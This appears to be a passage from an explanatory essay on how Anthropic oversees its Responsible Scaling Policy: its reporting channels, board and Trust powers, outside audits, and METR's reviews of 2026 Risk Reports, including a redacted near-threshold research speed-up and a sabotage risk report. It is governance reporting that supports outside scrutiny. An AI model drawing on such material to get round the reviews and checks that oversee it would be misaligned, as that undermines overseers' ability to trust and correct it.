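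One user doubted that any director was independent enough and argued that outsiders should assume a chief executive has picked the board unless they see evidence otherwise. Another replied that the Trust had formally chosen one director, Jay Kreps, and that investors had probably chosen another, Yasmin Razavi. Hatfield-Dodds did not think personal incentives were useful for predicting what directors would do. He also said he would normally just raise a concern in a company chat channel, where he was confident colleagues would welcome it.

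By February 2026, Anthropic had a formal reporting policy that employees could consult, and it had made the policy public. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, noted that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not released. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be able to use the channel. The officer is still the usual recipient. Employees can choose someone else, but Anthropic redacted the names of the alternatives in the public copy. Staff can presumably see the names, so the redaction mostly keeps outsiders from checking whether any of those people are independent of the officer.

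Since July 2026, version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has also protected the employee. In it, Anthropic promises that staff can choose among several recipients for their reports, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The two texts are compatible if one of the hidden names belongs to a director, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that. Version 3.4 guarantees that a director will receive a complaint about the officer, while a list of alternatives helps only if the employee picks the right name. If the employee sends the report to the officer by default, someone has to notice that it is about the officer and forward it.

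The guarantee also does not give the LessWrong users what they asked for. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors, so Anthropic could keep its promise by sending the complaint to either of them. The executive who does not report to the officer could also be the chief executive, who would have approved the same model.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, but the policy does not name an investigator or bar the officer from taking part. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, which should make it harder to hide a report. The policy does not specify who writes the update.

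Staff also have to trust the officer who receives their complaints. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. McCandlish, then the officer, replied that Anthropic was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose that they existed. Habryka said the ones he had seen clearly forbade it, and Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said the same of his. Anthropic has since promised that no such clause will prevent anyone from raising safety concerns, which helps to explain its high mark from SaferAI for letting staff speak up. But an employee who remembered the episode might well have hesitated to send a complaint to McCandlish.

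### What the board and the Trust can stop

The board used to have more say over testing. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in version 2.0 because, it said, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

The board and the Trust must now approve a Risk Report only if it relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. But Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and it justifies its decision even partly by comparison with them. A report could therefore contain a long analysis of competitors and need only the two executives' approval.

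In March 2026, GovAI suggested a simpler rule requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. The researchers thought this would add little burden and make the company meaningfully more accountable. Anthropic has not adopted it.

Anthropic did strengthen the Trust a few weeks later. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers but needs the trustees' approval, and it must brief the trustees regularly on its models and their risks. The trustees are better informed as a result, but they still cannot block an ordinary release, and a review they request may stay private. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not yet requested one when the August report came out.

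The dispute over how much the trustees could pressure management is older. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the required size. He reasoned that investors might reach it easily if Amazon and Google held enough shares, and that this possibility alone could stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. He suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details secret because they were embarrassing.

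A commenter objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a president has real power even though legislators can sometimes override a veto. The commenter would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Someone else offered a more innocent reason for the secrecy. Anthropic might have feared that a strong Trust would alarm investors, who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive and then take him back.

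Anthropic has since disclosed much more about its structure in order to sell shares. Stein-Perlman was mainly concerned about outside investors, but on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust. This is arguably worse for the Trust's ability to check the officer, because both people named to the post are founders.

A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another site where people discuss AI risk, also raised doubts about the board. Its author argued that directors chosen by the Trust might be unable to dismiss the chief executive, depending on an agreement with investors that was not public. The author also found no evidence that Reed Hastings, a director appointed by the Trust, cared much about catastrophic risk from AI. According to the post, people familiar with the leaders' thinking said that the wording of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not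 really affect the leaders' decisions, but this is weak evidence because those people were anonymous.

The post's author also wrote that Anthropic had dropped two promises in version 2.0 without announcing it: to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. The policy's changelog supports this. Its entry for version 2.0 mentions neither change, and the second appears only under version 2.1, five months later. The board is supposed to approve changes to the policy, so the directors either missed these or knew about them and did not insist on telling the public.

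### The 2024 argument about outside audits

When version 2.0 of the policy came out, Stein-Perlman complained that the procedure for big decisions was little more than "CEO and RSO decide" (the RSO is the Responsible Scaling Officer). He accepted that Anthropic could not specify every safeguard years in advance, but he thought this made the procedure very important. He thought a more ambitious procedure would include strong audits by outsiders.

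Hatfield-Dodds replied that he knew of no organisation able to do the audits. METR itself had said it did not fill that role. Anthropic had promised to consult outside experts and fund new evaluators. He thought an audit was not currently a real option, so the company could not be blamed for lacking ambition.

Stein-Perlman read METR's position differently. He said METR had been keen to try auditing but had worked under confidentiality agreements and without enough access to evaluate models properly. Anthropic could offer better access before release and let METR publish what it found.

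A member of METR's staff then mostly agreed with Stein-Perlman. The staff member said that METR was short of people, could not promise thorough evaluations for every large company at short notice, and did not want the public to think wrongly that it was officially overseeing the companies. But the bigger obstacle, in the staff member's view, was the companies' willingness to share access and information, and it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that Anthropic was eager for oversight and simply had nobody to provide it. The staff member listed some checks that would take less work, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it made decisions.

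Later events support METR's account. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that by October 2025 Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by its models. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. METR may well have become more capable in those two years, but Anthropic also had to decide to give it access.

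### The rules for outside reviewers

The policy provides for two kinds of outside check. One of these, an annual procedural review, would probably catch a lapse like the late evaluations in the policy's first year, but not a bad decision that was properly documented.

External review of a Risk Report goes further, because the reviewer comments on the reasoning, the overall level of risk and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for these reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and those above them also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. A reviewer should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation.

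The rules on timing are looser. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, normally after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. Even then, reviewers would be commenting on a decision the two executives had already made.

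In March 2026 GovAI concluded that the Risk Reports still relied largely on self-reporting. Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact, and it had to bring in a reviewer only in narrow circumstances. The company had argued that no established organisations existed for this work. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them.

In September, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. It is also paying Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc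 (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture has many other clients, so it does not depend on Anthropic. It is less clear whether a paid contractor has "a financial interest" in Anthropic. If Anthropic wanted Accenture to review a Risk Report, the officer would interpret that phrase, although the Trust would still have to approve the choice.

### What METR found in the August report

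The August 2026 Risk Report is a useful test of outside review because METR could compare its public and private versions. They differed on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's own research.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research depends largely on whether the pace of progress has doubled, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. Anthropic rewrote this definition in February, revised it in April and narrowed it again on 8 July to exclude cases in which AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, so the officer helps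 define the threshold and also judges whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this in August. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

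Anthropic's public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the company was to a threshold that matters a great deal under its own policy. The chief executive and the officer still approved the report. Employees with the full text could have noticed the same difference and complained internally, but METR was able to tell the public.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed about Anthropic's "early warning threshold", and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

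METR had found a related weakness in the February report. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). It also doubted the survey evidence, because its own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and in May it published one review of the existing text and another that took the planned changes into account (METR, 2026). Outside review can apparently improve a report, even if it comes too late to affect the original decision.

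The November review depended on unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

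Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and describes the missing evidence as far as Anthropic allowed. The public has replaced some of its trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. This is an improvement because METR has no shares to protect, but the correction arrived almost twelve weeks after the report.

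Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because either an observed or an expected doubling counts. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could already have been planning the statement.

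The statement could also make outside review of significantly redacted reports mandatory, because that rule applies once a model has crossed the threshold. But if the threshold is met mainly because of future models, someone could argue that no current model has crossed it, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy.
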